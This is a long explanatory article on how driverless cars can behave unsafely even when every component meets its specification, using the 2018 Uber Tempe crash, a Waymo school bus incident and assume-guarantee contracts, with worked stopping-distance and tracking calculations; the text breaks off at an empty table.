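# System-level failures in automated driving: how a driverless car can behave unsafely when its parts work as specified

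## The parts of a driverless car and what each is specified to do

A driverless car is a road vehicle that completes whole trips with nobody at the controls. The most familiar kind is the robotaxi, which carries paying passengers. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs robotaxis in Los Angeles, Phoenix, Dallas and other American cities. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the company's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver.

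A driverless car combines sensors, computers, software modules, brakes and steering, and people support it remotely while it drives. Each part's specification states what it must deliver and under what assumptions. A system-level failure is unsafe behaviour that results from how parts, people and surroundings interact, and that cannot be explained by any single part breaching its specification. Understanding such a failure requires knowing what the parts are and what each passes to the next.

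### Driver assistance and automated driving

The automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while engaged. The term comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a document from the engineering body SAE International that is usually called J3016. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full).

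Up to Level 2, the technology assists a human driver. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of traffic jam assist, which steers and controls speed at the same time on a congested freeway while the driver watches the road, ready to take over at any moment. From Level 3 upwards, an ADS does all the driving while it is engaged, though at Level 3 a person must still take over on request. A Level 4 system must cope with its own failures and bring the car to a safe stop without relying on a person to take over, but only within stated limits on where and when it drives. Level 5 has no such limits. Waymo describes its robotaxis as Level 4.

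SAE International defines its levels of driving automation by the roles that the design expects the driver and the system to play, regardless of what either actually does. A driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. Similarly, "Level 4" describes what a robotaxi's designers intend it to handle, not how well it drives. The levels don't cover automatic emergency braking, because it intervenes only for a moment.

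A Level 4 system is designed to operate only within its operational design domain (ODD), a set of conditions that includes roads, weather and speeds. The full SAE definition, quoted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026), also covers time of day and the presence or absence of particular kinds of traffic.

In a real ODD, software enforces some limits and people are responsible for keeping to others. The best-documented example belongs to a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal investigator, contains engineering detail that companies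 rarely release. Uber restricted testing in the area to speeds of 45 mph or less, to urban and rural roads other than highways, and to weather without heavy rain or snow. It allowed testing in the dark. The software enforced the geographical limit by letting the ADS engage only on routes that Uber had already mapped. The person in the driver's seat was responsible for keeping the car out of bad weather.

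### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

The woman in Tempe was pushing a bicycle across a multi-lane road, away from any crosswalk, as the car approached at 45 mph. Uber's experimental design is now old, but its sequence of jobs is still the standard way to describe an ADS. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, has nearly the same list: localization, perception, prediction, planning and control, plus a function that checks whether the system is performing properly.

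Localization runs continuously to establish where the car is on its route, and the later stages depend on that position. Uber's software located the car by comparing sensor measurements with a detailed map of kerbs, lane markings, signals and buildings.

**Sensing** measures the street around the car. The Uber car had one lidar on the roof, which measured distance by timing reflected laser light and had a range of over 100 metres in every direction. Eight radars did the same with radio waves, and eleven cameras supplied images. The sensors passed on the pedestrian only as laser returns, radio echoes and a patch of pixels. Waymo uses the same three kinds of sensor. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that better AI cannot make up for what the sensors miss. Tesla, which relies on cameras alone,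 rejects this view.

**Detection** groups the measurements into an object with a position, and classification gives the object a label. Uber's software had four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist, and "other" for unknown objects. It first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, a distance of about 110 metres at 45 mph.

**Tracking** links successive detections into a single object and calculates its heading and velocity. The next stage receives a list of objects, each with a label, position, velocity and past positions.

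**Prediction** estimates where each object will go. Uber's software generated several possible paths for an object, using its history and a goal typical of its label. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. A pedestrian far from a crosswalk had no such goal. The software could still predict a crossing from the pedestrian's observed velocity, but only if it kept detecting the person and classifying them as a pedestrian. It treated an object labeled "other" as stationary. The NTSB found that in Tempe the ADS never classified the woman correctly or predicted her path.

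The **planner** compares the predicted paths with the car's own intended path. If they cross, the planner changes the car's speed or direction, usually gently, and sends a new trajectory to the controller. The **controller** turns the trajectory into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes, and the actuators carry them out.

In a modular system like this one, engineers can build and test each stage separately. An end-to-end model, the kind Axios attributes to Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, is a single neural network that turns raw sensor data into steering commands. It has the same capabilities, but only implicitly, as Brettin and colleagues note. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design between the two. The components exchange learned numerical representations and train together, but they also produce explicit lists of objects and road features, and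 a separate onboard layer checks the planned trajectory.

### What a component specification contains

A usable specification lists the part's inputs, the assumptions about them, the required output, the time allowed and the error rate the designers will tolerate. A hypothetical specification for a pedestrian detector might require it to use lidar and camera data from clean sensors in dry weather to report any upright adult within 80 metres, take no more than a fifth of a second, and miss no more than one adult in some very large number. The assumptions matter as much as the error rate, because the detector can miss someone who is crouching, or miss anyone when the lens is dirty, and still meet its specification.

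The table gives one example for each stage, drawn mostly from the Uber car. The outputs and limits come from the NTSB. The assumptions are inferences from the design the investigators describe. The last column uses error types that Khan and colleagues collected from earlier research and company reports. A full specification would set a permitted rate for each error.

| Stage | Input and assumption | Required output, with limits | Error to count |
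|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing (long-range radar) | Radio echoes; the object lies within a 20-degree field of view | Distance to objects up to 180 metres away | Sensor fault |
| Detection | Lidar, radar and camera data; one of the four labels fits | Position and label | Missed object, "ghost" object, wrong label |
| Tracking | Successive detections; they belong to the same object | Heading and velocity, with priority for recent observations | Wrong position or orientation |
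| Prediction | Label and history; the label is right | Several possible paths, updated with each new position | Wrong trajectory |
| Planning | Predicted paths; they include the dangerous one | A path free of conflict; in an emergency, a one-second wait before braking | Unsafe trajectory |
| Control | A braking command; it arrives in time | Deceleration up to 7 m/s², building up by at most 5 m/s² each second | Braking or steering fault |

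Uber included the one-second wait because it worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for no reason. When the software found that only hard braking would prevent a collision, it waited one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the human operator took over. It then braked, up to the limits in the last row, if that was enough to avoid the collision. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

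At 45 mph the car covers 20 metres during the one-second wait. Braking within the limits then takes about another 42 metres, so the car needs a little over 60 metres to stop. Tempe police judged the same vehicle capable of decelerating at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in roughly 22 metres once the brakes took hold. The longer distance involves no malfunction. The NTSB reported that by the time the software recognised that the car was about to hit the pedestrian, the situation already required more than the "response specifications" of its braking allowed. Engineers call this kind of shortfall in specification or performance a functional insufficiency.

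Regulators also write component specifications. A June 2026 proposal for the federal brake standard would measure an automated car's stopping distance from the moment the ADS transmits its electronic braking command (summarised in Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). This is a sensible way to test a brake, but it means a brake can pass no matter how late the ADS sends the command.

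### The people around the car

During testing, a safety driver sits behind the wheel. Uber required its safety drivers to watch the road and the ADS, to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal, and to take over in an emergency. These rules are in effect a component specification, and their main assumption is that the driver is paying attention.

When nobody is in the driver's seat, a remote assistant can give the ADS information or advice while the ADS keeps driving. In remote driving, by contrast, a distant person steers and brakes directly. A remote assistant may give only a one-word answer. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent an agent in Michigan a yes-or-no question about the bus's signals, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*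 (2026). The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body, publishes voluntary guidance on training and assessing remote assistants and on designing the screens they use (AVSC, 2026).

The fleet operator runs the service and decides where the cars may go. It can restrict them more than regulators require. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026, Associated Press) reported that Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market where it offered them, although the ban covered only California.

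An ADS has to respond to police officers when they close a road or hold back traffic, even though they are not part of the engineered system. Since July 2026, a California officer who sees an apparent traffic violation by a driverless car may issue a notice of noncompliance, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington (2026). Local officials there can also keep driverless cars out of certain areas in an emergency, according to *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026).

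### The agencies and the limits of their evidence

Three public bodies produce most of what outsiders know about failures. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal vehicle safety standards, investigates suspected defects and oversees recalls, in which manufacturers must give notice of safety defects and remedy them. The NTSB investigates crashes and incidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants permits to test and deploy driverless cars and can restrict where they run. On 11 November 2026, it barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after they repeatedly entered construction zones, as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

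Driverless-car companies seldom publish component specifications. When Waymo described its architecture in December 2025, *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) said the company had revealed "a little more of its secret sauce". The description covers what the components exchange but gives no required detection range, response time or error rate.

Mandatory reports are numerous but of limited help. Companies that test in California must tell the DMV each year about disengagements, the occasions when the ADS or the test driver ended automated driving. Khan and colleagues analysed 14,778 of these reports from 2022 and 2023 and found distinct descriptions in only about 4 per cent, because the state supplies no set categories and many companies repeat stock phrases. Apple alone filed 73 per cent of the 2022 reports. Khan and colleagues found that prediction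 problems were the most common known cause, at 24 per cent of disengagements with a known cause, but they caution that their categories mostly capture functional insufficiencies rather than root causes.

Efforts to make more information public have a mixed record. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing a developmental automated driving system on public roads. NHTSA (2020) restated this recommendation in its reply. Mondaq reports that in June 2026 NHTSA withdrew its proposal for a voluntary federal programme on the safety and transparency of automated vehicles.

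A claim that a part "met its specification" is often an inference, and the strength of the evidence can vary between parts in the same event. In Tempe, investigators examined the Volvo's brakes and other mechanical systems and found no defects that could have affected its performance, which is direct evidence about those parts. For the school bus event in Austin, the NTSB has published the car's question and the agent's answer. The agent answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. In its preliminary account, the NTSB does not state how reliably Waymo required the software to recognise those signals, or what the agent could see on the screen.

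## What makes a failure a system-level failure

A failure is system-level when the interaction of parts, people and surroundings explains the unsafe behaviour, rather than any single part's breach of its specification. Behaviour can be unsafe even if nobody is hurt, as when a robotaxi drives past a school bus while children are boarding.

A faulty part accounts for a crash if the car would have stayed safe had the part done what its designers specified. Investigators who take a crashed car apart will often find something slightly out of order, but a worn wiper blade doesn't by itself make the crash a component failure.

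### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

The idea is older than driverless cars. *System safety engineering* (2014), a commentary on the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quotes her statement that "Safety is a system property, not a component property". Her book *Engineering a Safer World* gives the full argument, starting from definitions. A component fails when it does not perform its intended function, which its requirements define. Reliability is the probability that the component meets those requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. Because reliability depends only on meeting requirements, a component can be perfectly reliable even when meeting a requirement leads to an accident.

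Leveson's example is the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed while descending to Mars. Its landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded. Engineers expected this noise, and it broke no requirement for the legs. But the software engineers had been told to treat such signals as touchdown, so the software shut down the descent engines while the craft was still in the air. Making the legs or the software more reliable would not have prevented the crash, because both worked as specified. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. In a component failure accident, one or more parts break, and engineers usually treat the breakages as random.

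She also gives the example of a driver who brakes too late to avoid hitting the car in front. Nobody concludes that the brakes failed. They worked, but avoiding the crash required more than they were designed to do. The same was true of the brakes on the Volvo in Tempe.

An unreliable machine can also be safe, if every breakdown leaves it in a harmless state. Operators who ignore a procedure are unreliable, but Leveson notes that they have sometimes prevented accidents by doing so, while the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant contributed to one by following their instructions. Safety rules can also conflict. Train doors must stay shut unless the train is standing at a platform, but they must open anywhere in an evacuation. A designer who assigns these rules to separate modules without deciding which takes priority creates a hazard, even though each module is correct.

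Examples like these show that reliable parts can form an unsafe system, but not how often this happens in spacecraft or cars.

### Broken parts, insufficiencies, shared causes and human error

The car industry divides this subject between two international standards. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction, including hazards from the interaction of such systems. A malfunction is a departure from what the system's designers intended. It may be random, as when a memory chip wears out, or systematic, as when a coding error affects every car that runs the software. Part 9 expressly excludes "the nominal performance" of these systems, which is how well they do their job when nothing is wrong with them.

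ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned. It defines a functional insufficiency as an insufficiency of specification or of performance, in the vehicle as a whole or in one of its elements (ISO, 2022). *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) gives an example of each. The specification is insufficient if engineers choose an object detector whose range is too short for the roads where the car will drive, and the performance is insufficient if the detector misses too many obstacles. An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) describes a highway system driving in good weather, well inside its ODD, that reaches a stretch of road where glare exceeds what its front camera can handle. The study analyzed a generic design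 on paper, using an earlier edition of the standard, and listed 59 potential triggering events that involve the limits of sensors, algorithms and the system, and 22 that involve foreseeable misuse.

System-level failure and functional insufficiency overlap a great deal, but they aren't the same. A detector that misses more obstacles than its specification permits has a performance insufficiency, and if that alone explains the crash, the failure is in the detector, not at the system level. A broken part can also trigger a system-level failure. Suppose a sensor fails, the ADS responds as designed by stopping in the lane, and a truck hits the stationary car. ISO 26262 covers the sensor fault, but the decision to stop in the lane explains most of the crash. The two categories overlap most clearly in a case that ISO 21448 describes in a note to its definition, where the inadequate outputs of several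 elements combine to produce hazardous behaviour that none would have produced alone.

The boundary between the standards may move. In July 2024 ISO marked Part 9 of ISO 26262 for revision, and in October 2025 it marked ISO 21448 for revision too.

A common-cause failure can look like a failure of the whole system because it defeats redundancy. ISO 26262 defines it as the failure of two or more elements that results directly from a single event or root cause. In one of its examples, the system compares two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state if their readings differ by 5 °C or more. If a single event makes both sensors wrong in the same way, their readings still agree and the check doesn't detect the error. Each sensor has still broken its specification by reporting a false temperature. A cascading failure, in which one element's failure causes another's, also begins with an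 element that failed. By contrast, if low sun blinds two cameras whose specifications both exclude direct sunlight, neither camera has broken its specification. The designers relied on both cameras being kept out of direct sunlight and included no protection for when they weren't.

Operator error is harder to separate out, because people have no written specification. Leveson argues that context shapes all human behaviour, and that many accidents blamed on operators reflect flaws in their working environment. Taken to its limit, this argument would rule out operator error altogether, which seems too generous. A workable test is to treat the operator's role as a specification, which assumes that the person has the information, time, training and authority to do the job. An operator who had all four and still did the wrong thing is responsible for the error. If the screen did not show the hazard,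 or showed it only two seconds before impact, the role's assumptions failed first.

### The argument in assume-guarantee form

Computer scientists have a notation, the contract, that makes Leveson's argument exact. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) defines a contract for a component as a set of variables, a set of assumptions about them and a set of guarantees. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares such contracts to component datasheets.

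Write Aᵢ for what the designers of part i assume and Gᵢ for what they guarantee. The part meets its contract if Gᵢ holds whenever Aᵢ holds. When Aᵢ is false, the part can do anything at all and still conform. Let S be the safety goal, for instance that the car does not hit a pedestrian who crosses ahead of it. An argument from the parts to the safety of the vehicle then needs all of the following, in every situation the car meets:

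- each part meets its contract: if Aᵢ, then Gᵢ;
- every assumption A₁, A₂, … Aₙ is true, because the road makes it true or another part guarantees it;
- the guarantees together entail the goal: G₁ and G₂ and … and Gₙ ⟹ S.

Testing the parts one at a time can establish only the first item on this list, because the other two concern how the parts relate to each other or to the road.

Component guarantees can sometimes be combined to prove that a whole system is safe. Sharf, Besselink and colleagues (2020), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems*, used contracts made of linear constraints to prove that a simulated pair of automated vehicles met a safety specification. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a coordinating program that authorises vehicles' movements so that, if every contract holds, the traffic as a whole obeys a given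 set of traffic rules. But the coordinator in that proof uses the vehicles' positions and motion, and someone must first break the overall requirement down into contracts. On a city street, the car has to estimate positions from imperfect sensors, and nobody has a complete list of what the street may contain.

The argument can break down in three ways even though every part meets its contract.

A system-level failure can happen when one part depends on a false assumption about another. The lander's software assumed that the legs would send no signal before touchdown, but the designers of the legs had never guaranteed this. In Tempe, Uber's prediction software relied on the previous stage to label the pedestrian correctly, but that stage never did.

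The guarantees can also be too weak in combination to meet the system's goal, even when every assumption holds and every part meets its specification. Timing is a common cause. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that one missed detection is usually harmless, because the car can brake a little harder afterwards, but repeated misses on the approach to an obstacle can cause a collision. Suppose a detector runs ten times a second and its designers guarantee that it misses a visible pedestrian in no more than 1 per cent of frames. That guarantee allows ten misses in 1,000 frames even if they are consecutive, and a car doing 40 mph covers about 18 metres during ten consecutive misses. Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose starting from the vehicle's hazardous behaviour, calculating which sequences of errors in each module would produce it, and limiting how often those sequences may occur.

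Finally, a requirement may have no owner. Becker and colleagues describe a highway system that follows the car in front when the lane markings disappear. If that car swerves, the follower will too, unless some part of the system is responsible for checking whether the lead car is fit to follow. They suggest comparing the lead car's path with surrounding landmarks. ISO 21448 gives a simpler example, in which the parking brake comes on while the automated driving function is active. Both functions may be correct, but somebody has to be responsible for the combination.

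Strictly speaking, an unassigned requirement is a special case of a weak guarantee, because no component guarantees that the requirement will be met. It deserves separate treatment because the remedy is to give the requirement an owner, rather than to tighten the numbers in an existing guarantee.

### A car that cannot stop in time

A hypothetical example shows the effect of weak guarantees. A car is travelling at 17.9 m/s (40 mph) when a pedestrian steps into its path and becomes visible at 50 metres. The car must detect her, confirm the track (wait for enough successive detections to be confident that the object is real), plan a response and brake. Each step takes the maximum time its specification permits.

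| Step | Specified limit | Distance the car covers |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5 s | 9.0 m |
| Track confirmation | 1.0 s | 17.9 m |
| Planning | 0.3 s | 5.4 m |
| Braking to a standstill | 6 m/s² | 26.7 m |
| Total | | about 59 m |

At 17.9 m/s (40 mph), the car covers 32.2 metres in the 1.8 seconds before the brakes take hold. That leaves 17.8 of the original 50 metres, but the braking distance at 6 m/s² is v²/2a = 17.9² ÷ 12, or 26.7 metres. The speed at impact is √(17.9² − 2 × 6 × 17.8), or about 10 m/s (23 mph).

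Every step finished within its specified time. The car could have stopped if the delays had totalled no more than 1.3 seconds, but the specifications permitted 1.8, and the extra half-second can't be attributed to any one step. An engineer could remove it by halving the confirmation time. Raising the braking limit to about 9 m/s², roughly what Tempe police thought the Uber test car could achieve, would also work. So would driving at 16 m/s (36 mph), or keeping to roads where pedestrians come into view at 59 metres or more. Each change would let the car stop with almost no room to spare, so a real design would need an added margin. Each also has drawbacks. Quicker confirmation, for example, means more false alarms, and Uber introduced its one-second wait because it was worried about those. Harder braking throws passengers forward and gives the driver behind less time to react.

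The same four parts are safe on a road where the pedestrian appears at 60 metres, because the car stops about a metre before reaching the pedestrian. A safety claim for a part therefore means little unless it states the setting in which the part is used.

This simplified example assumes that the brakes act instantly and that the ADS waits to confirm the track before slowing, though a real ADS might well start slowing sooner. The figures do not describe any deployed car.

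The example also shows why design documents matter: they help distinguish crashes that look identical to a bystander but have different causes. Suppose the designers had written down that pedestrians always come into view at 60 metres or more, and a parked van hid this one until 50. Then the crash results from a failed assumption. If they had adopted 50 metres as a case the car must handle but never added up the times, the guarantees were too weak. If nobody had the task of matching the car's speed to how far it could see, the requirement was unassigned.

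### Is there always a defect somewhere?

An engineer could argue that the car in the example does have a defect, because a wrong requirement is as much a defect as a cracked brake disc. If the car had to stop within 50 metres, the requirement for a one-second confirmation time was wrong. ISO 21448 partly supports this view, stating that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, a category that ISO 26262 already covers.

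After a crash, it is always possible to find a requirement that would have prevented it, but here there are several. Changing the confirmation time, the braking limit, the speed or the choice of roads would each have been enough, so calling one of them the defect is a design decision made after the event. The problem is also harder to find by testing parts. Testing a cracked disc reveals the crack, but repeated tests of the detector, the tracker, the planner or the brakes would never reveal the missing half-second. ISO gives a similar reason for its separate standard. ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that the intended functionality is safe, so different measures are needed when it isn't.

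The sceptic is right about some cases. Uber's prediction software assumed that an object labelled "other" would stand still, a rule that is hard to defend on any street where unfamiliar things move, whatever the rest of the car does. The software met its specification, so this still fits the definition of a system-level failure, but calling it a bad rule explains that step about as well.

### Can the label be wrong, and whom does it excuse?

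Every crash involves interactions, so we need to say what evidence would show that a crash is not a system-level failure. Suppose the logs in the example had shown that the tracker took 1.0 seconds when its specification allowed 0.4. A conforming tracker would have let the car stop in 48 metres, so this would be a component failure, not a system-level one. Now suppose the specification allowed 1.0 seconds and the tracker took 1.6. The car would hit the pedestrian at about 15 m/s instead of 10. The breach would have made the crash much worse, but a conforming tracker would not have prevented it, and an account of the crash should report both facts.

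Anyone who calls a failure system-level must also name the gap, because investigators who find nothing broken may have searched poorly. A nuclear example in *System safety* (2018), another commentary on Leveson's work, suggests that the term is too broad to guide anyone unless the gap is named. Workers who pour a fissile liquid from a vessel of one shape into another risk setting off a chain reaction. Managers can respond with training and supervision, or engineers can store the liquid in containers that physically cannot come close together. Both are changes to the system, so the term alone doesn't help anyone choose between them. A more specific diagnosis, such as "safety depended on every worker remembering the rule", favours the containers.

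Developers have an obvious reason to call a failure "system-level", since the term implies that nothing was broken. But describing the failure in terms of contracts does little to excuse them. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (Phan-Minh, 2019) presents help with assigning blame as one of the attractions of such contracts. A supplier whose tracker met its contract has a good defence, but the company that chose the tracker, set the speed and put the car on the road does not, because its job was to check that the assumptions held and that the guarantees were sufficient together. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson wants accident models to go beyond assigning blame so that engineers learn about all the factors involved. An investigator can look for all those factors without absolving anybody.

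Developers could find a better excuse in the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, he argued that some technologies will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent, because their parts interact in unexpected ways and depend on each other so tightly that problems spread before anyone understands them. If robotaxis belong in this class, their developers could call a crash inevitable. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. They accept that redundancy adds complexity and can backfire. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium installed in a Michigan reactor as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But designers can also remove hazards, simplify the system, or make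 its parts less dependent on each other. Air traffic controllers, for instance, keep aircraft far enough apart to leave themselves time to correct their own mistakes. Designers also don't have to foresee every cause of an accident to prepare for it, just as ships carry lifeboats without anyone knowing what might sink them.

For a driverless car, the nearest equivalent is probably to slow down when it can't see far ahead. That helps whether the underlying problem is a slow tracker, a parked van or a wet road. Still, the industry experts whom Becker and colleagues interviewed agreed that developers are unlikely ever to identify all the unsafe scenarios they don't yet know about. A crash in one of those scenarios may not be due to anyone's negligence, but that is harder to argue when a simple calculation of stopping distance would have revealed the problem.

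### Cars without component specifications

An end-to-end network has no separate parts for perception or prediction, so nobody has written a specification for either. Saying that every part met its specification therefore seems meaningless.

Contracts need a boundary, which can run around the whole network instead of between perception and planning. In the constructed example, a suitable guarantee would be that the network commands full braking within 1.3 seconds of a pedestrian coming into view. Testers can measure that without knowing what happens inside the network. The network still depends on cameras, brakes, maps, remote assistants and a fleet operator, each with its own assumptions. ISO 21448 already allows for insufficiencies of the vehicle as a whole. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), an industry white paper, likewise lists an automated vehicle's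 required capabilities separately from the elements that provide them.

This reply preserves the concept, but nobody can say which step inside the network used up the time. The classification is also only as informative as the specifications around the network. If the network's only specification is to drive safely, every crash it could have avoided breaches that specification and counts as a component failure, so the distinction between component and system-level failures is no longer useful.

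Modular designs have a milder form of the same problem. Czarnecki and Kuwajima observe that engineers can compare a perception output with ground truth, but that prediction and planning have no ground truth. A good prediction reflects the range of plausible futures, so engineers can't tell whether a prediction was good from what one pedestrian went on to do.

### Classifying a case

The definition and the replies to these objections lead to the following criteria.

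| Classification | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|
| Component failure | One part broke its specification while its assumptions held, and the car would have stayed safe if the part had conformed |
| Common-cause failure | One event made two or more parts break their specifications, and the car would have stayed safe if they had conformed |
| Operator error | A person had the information, time, training and authority that the role assumes, did not do what it requires, and would have kept the car safe by doing it |
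| System-level failure | No such breach accounts for the outcome, and the evidence identifies a failed assumption, weak guarantees or an unassigned requirement |
| Mixed | A breach made the outcome worse or more likely, but one of those three gaps would have left the car unsafe anyway |
| Cannot be told from public evidence | Missing specifications, logs or recordings leave two or more of the other classifications open |

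Functional insufficiency has no row of its own because it overlaps with the others. An insufficient specification usually indicates a system-level failure, while a part that performs below its own specification indicates a component failure.

The last row will be used often, partly because of company secrecy and partly because many specifications for perception are statistical. If designers permit a detector to miss one adult in a million, an investigator can't tell from a single miss in a single crash whether the detector broke its specification or the miss was one the specification allows. That would take the record of the whole fleet, which an investigator with one wrecked car doesn't have.

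On Leveson's account, the Mars Polar Lander is a clear system-level failure because an assumption failed and the requirements on both sides are known. The Tempe crash is only partly clear. The NTSB documented the one-second wait and the braking limits, which is direct evidence that the guarantees for the car's emergency response were too weak for the situation it had reached. The software also kept mislabelling the pedestrian, but an outsider cannot tell whether this broke a specification without knowing the permitted error rate.

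The NTSB's preliminary account of the Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin leaves open at least three classifications of the failure. If the flashing lights were clear on the screen and the remote agent had time to look, answering "No" was an operator error. If the screen didn't show the lights, the agent's role depended on a false assumption about what the agent could see. If the software should have recognised the signals without asking, a component may have failed before the question reached the agent in Michigan. A recording of what the agent saw would help decide between the first two, and the third depends on a recognition requirement that Waymo has not published.

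## Keeping track of people, objects and instructions over time

The lidar on Uber's test car had the pedestrian in Tempe in view for about five seconds, but the software never identified that she was walking across the road. Software can locate an object from one round of sensor measurements, called a frame. To work out where the object is going, it needs several frames and must match the measurements in them to the same object. Perception continuity means keeping a consistent record of an object or an instruction from one frame to the next, even when its label changes or something hides it. The constructed examples below assume ten frames a second.

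### How a tracker works

The tracker keeps a record, called a track, for every object. A track holds an estimated position and velocity, the uncertainty of both, a label, and the time of the last detection.

When a new frame arrives, the tracker first moves each track forward to the present. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s should be 0.14 metres further on after a tenth of a second. The tracker then pairs the predicted positions with the new detections so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, and rejects any pair too far apart to be the same object. Finally it corrects each track. In the Kalman filter, a standard method since the 1960s, the correction for a position has this form:

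new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The gain K lies between 0 and 1, and it is larger when the measurement is more reliable than the prediction. If the tracker predicts that the pedestrian is 2.14 metres from the kerb, the lidar measures 2.30 metres and K is 0.3, the new estimate is about 2.19 metres.

Estimating an object's velocity takes a longer history than estimating its position. If each measured position has a typical error of 0.15 metres, two positions a tenth of a second apart give a velocity with a typical error of 2.1 m/s, which is faster than most people walk. Fitting a straight line through the positions from n frames reduces the error to (σ/Δt) × √(12/(n(n² − 1))), where σ is the position error and Δt the time between frames. With five frames the error is about 0.5 m/s, and with ten it is less than 0.2 m/s. Radar can measure speed directly from a single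 echo, but only along the line between the radar and the object, so it helps least with somebody crossing in front of the car.

When a detection matches no existing track, the tracker starts a tentative one. It waits for more detections, for instance three in five frames, before confirming the track, because sensors sometimes detect things that aren't there.

If a van then drives between the car and the pedestrian, the detections stop. The tracker can "coast", moving the track forward at the last known velocity while the uncertainty grows. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s should have covered 2.8 metres after two seconds behind the van. If the velocity estimate was wrong by 0.5 m/s, the predicted position is off by a metre, and by more if she stopped or turned round. Trackers therefore delete a track after some time without a detection. With a short limit, the tracker drops people who are still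 there, and with a long one, the car brakes for people who have gone. Tracking can also fail at close range, as it did in San Francisco in 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi lost track of a woman trapped underneath it.

### Accurate frames and useless tracks

Testing a detector one frame at a time reveals very little about how well a tracker can follow objects using its output. Suppose a detector finds a crossing pedestrian in every frame, but her label changes from one frame to the next with probability 0.2, and the tracker erases her history at each change. Ten frames contain nine opportunities for a change, so her history survives all ten with probability 0.8⁹, or about 0.13. The average unbroken run is five frames, or half a second at ten frames per second.

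A classifier can behave like this without being very inaccurate. If there are two possible labels and each frame's error is independent of the others, the chance that the label changes from one frame to the next is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of frames labeled correctly. The label stays the same for ten frames only if all ten labels are right or all ten are wrong, which has probability p¹⁰ + (1 − p)¹⁰.

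| Frames with the right label | Chance of a change between frames | Chance that ten frames pass without a reset |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 95% | 0.095 | 0.60 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.90 |

At 89 per cent accuracy, the label changes as often as in the first example, but the system is more likely to keep the history. One wrong frame usually causes two changes, to the wrong label and back, so the changes cluster together. Real errors tend to occur in consecutive frames, so the label changes less often than in the table at the same accuracy, but it stays wrong for longer.

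Suppose the pedestrian is four metres to the left of the car's path and walking towards it at 1.4 m/s. With an intact history, the software predicts that she will enter the path in just under three seconds, and the car can slow down gently. After a reset, the software has one position and no velocity. If it then treats her as stationary, it predicts that she will remain four metres away, and the planner has no reason to slow the car, but she will walk 4.2 metres in the next three seconds. As the resets continue, the planner receives a series of stationary objects, each slightly closer to the car's path than the one before. Even at the end of an average run, the estimated velocity is wrong by about a third of her walking speed.

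Better classification would help, but a simpler fix is for the tracker to keep a person's position and velocity when their label changes, since neither depends on the label. The tracker can also treat the label as a running estimate, so that one odd frame barely changes it.

### The Tempe crash

Uber's software lost an object's history when it changed the object's label. The NTSB's final report uses the car's logs to reconstruct how the software classified and tracked Elaine Herzberg, the 49-year-old woman the car killed, as she pushed her bicycle from the car's left towards its lane.

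| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
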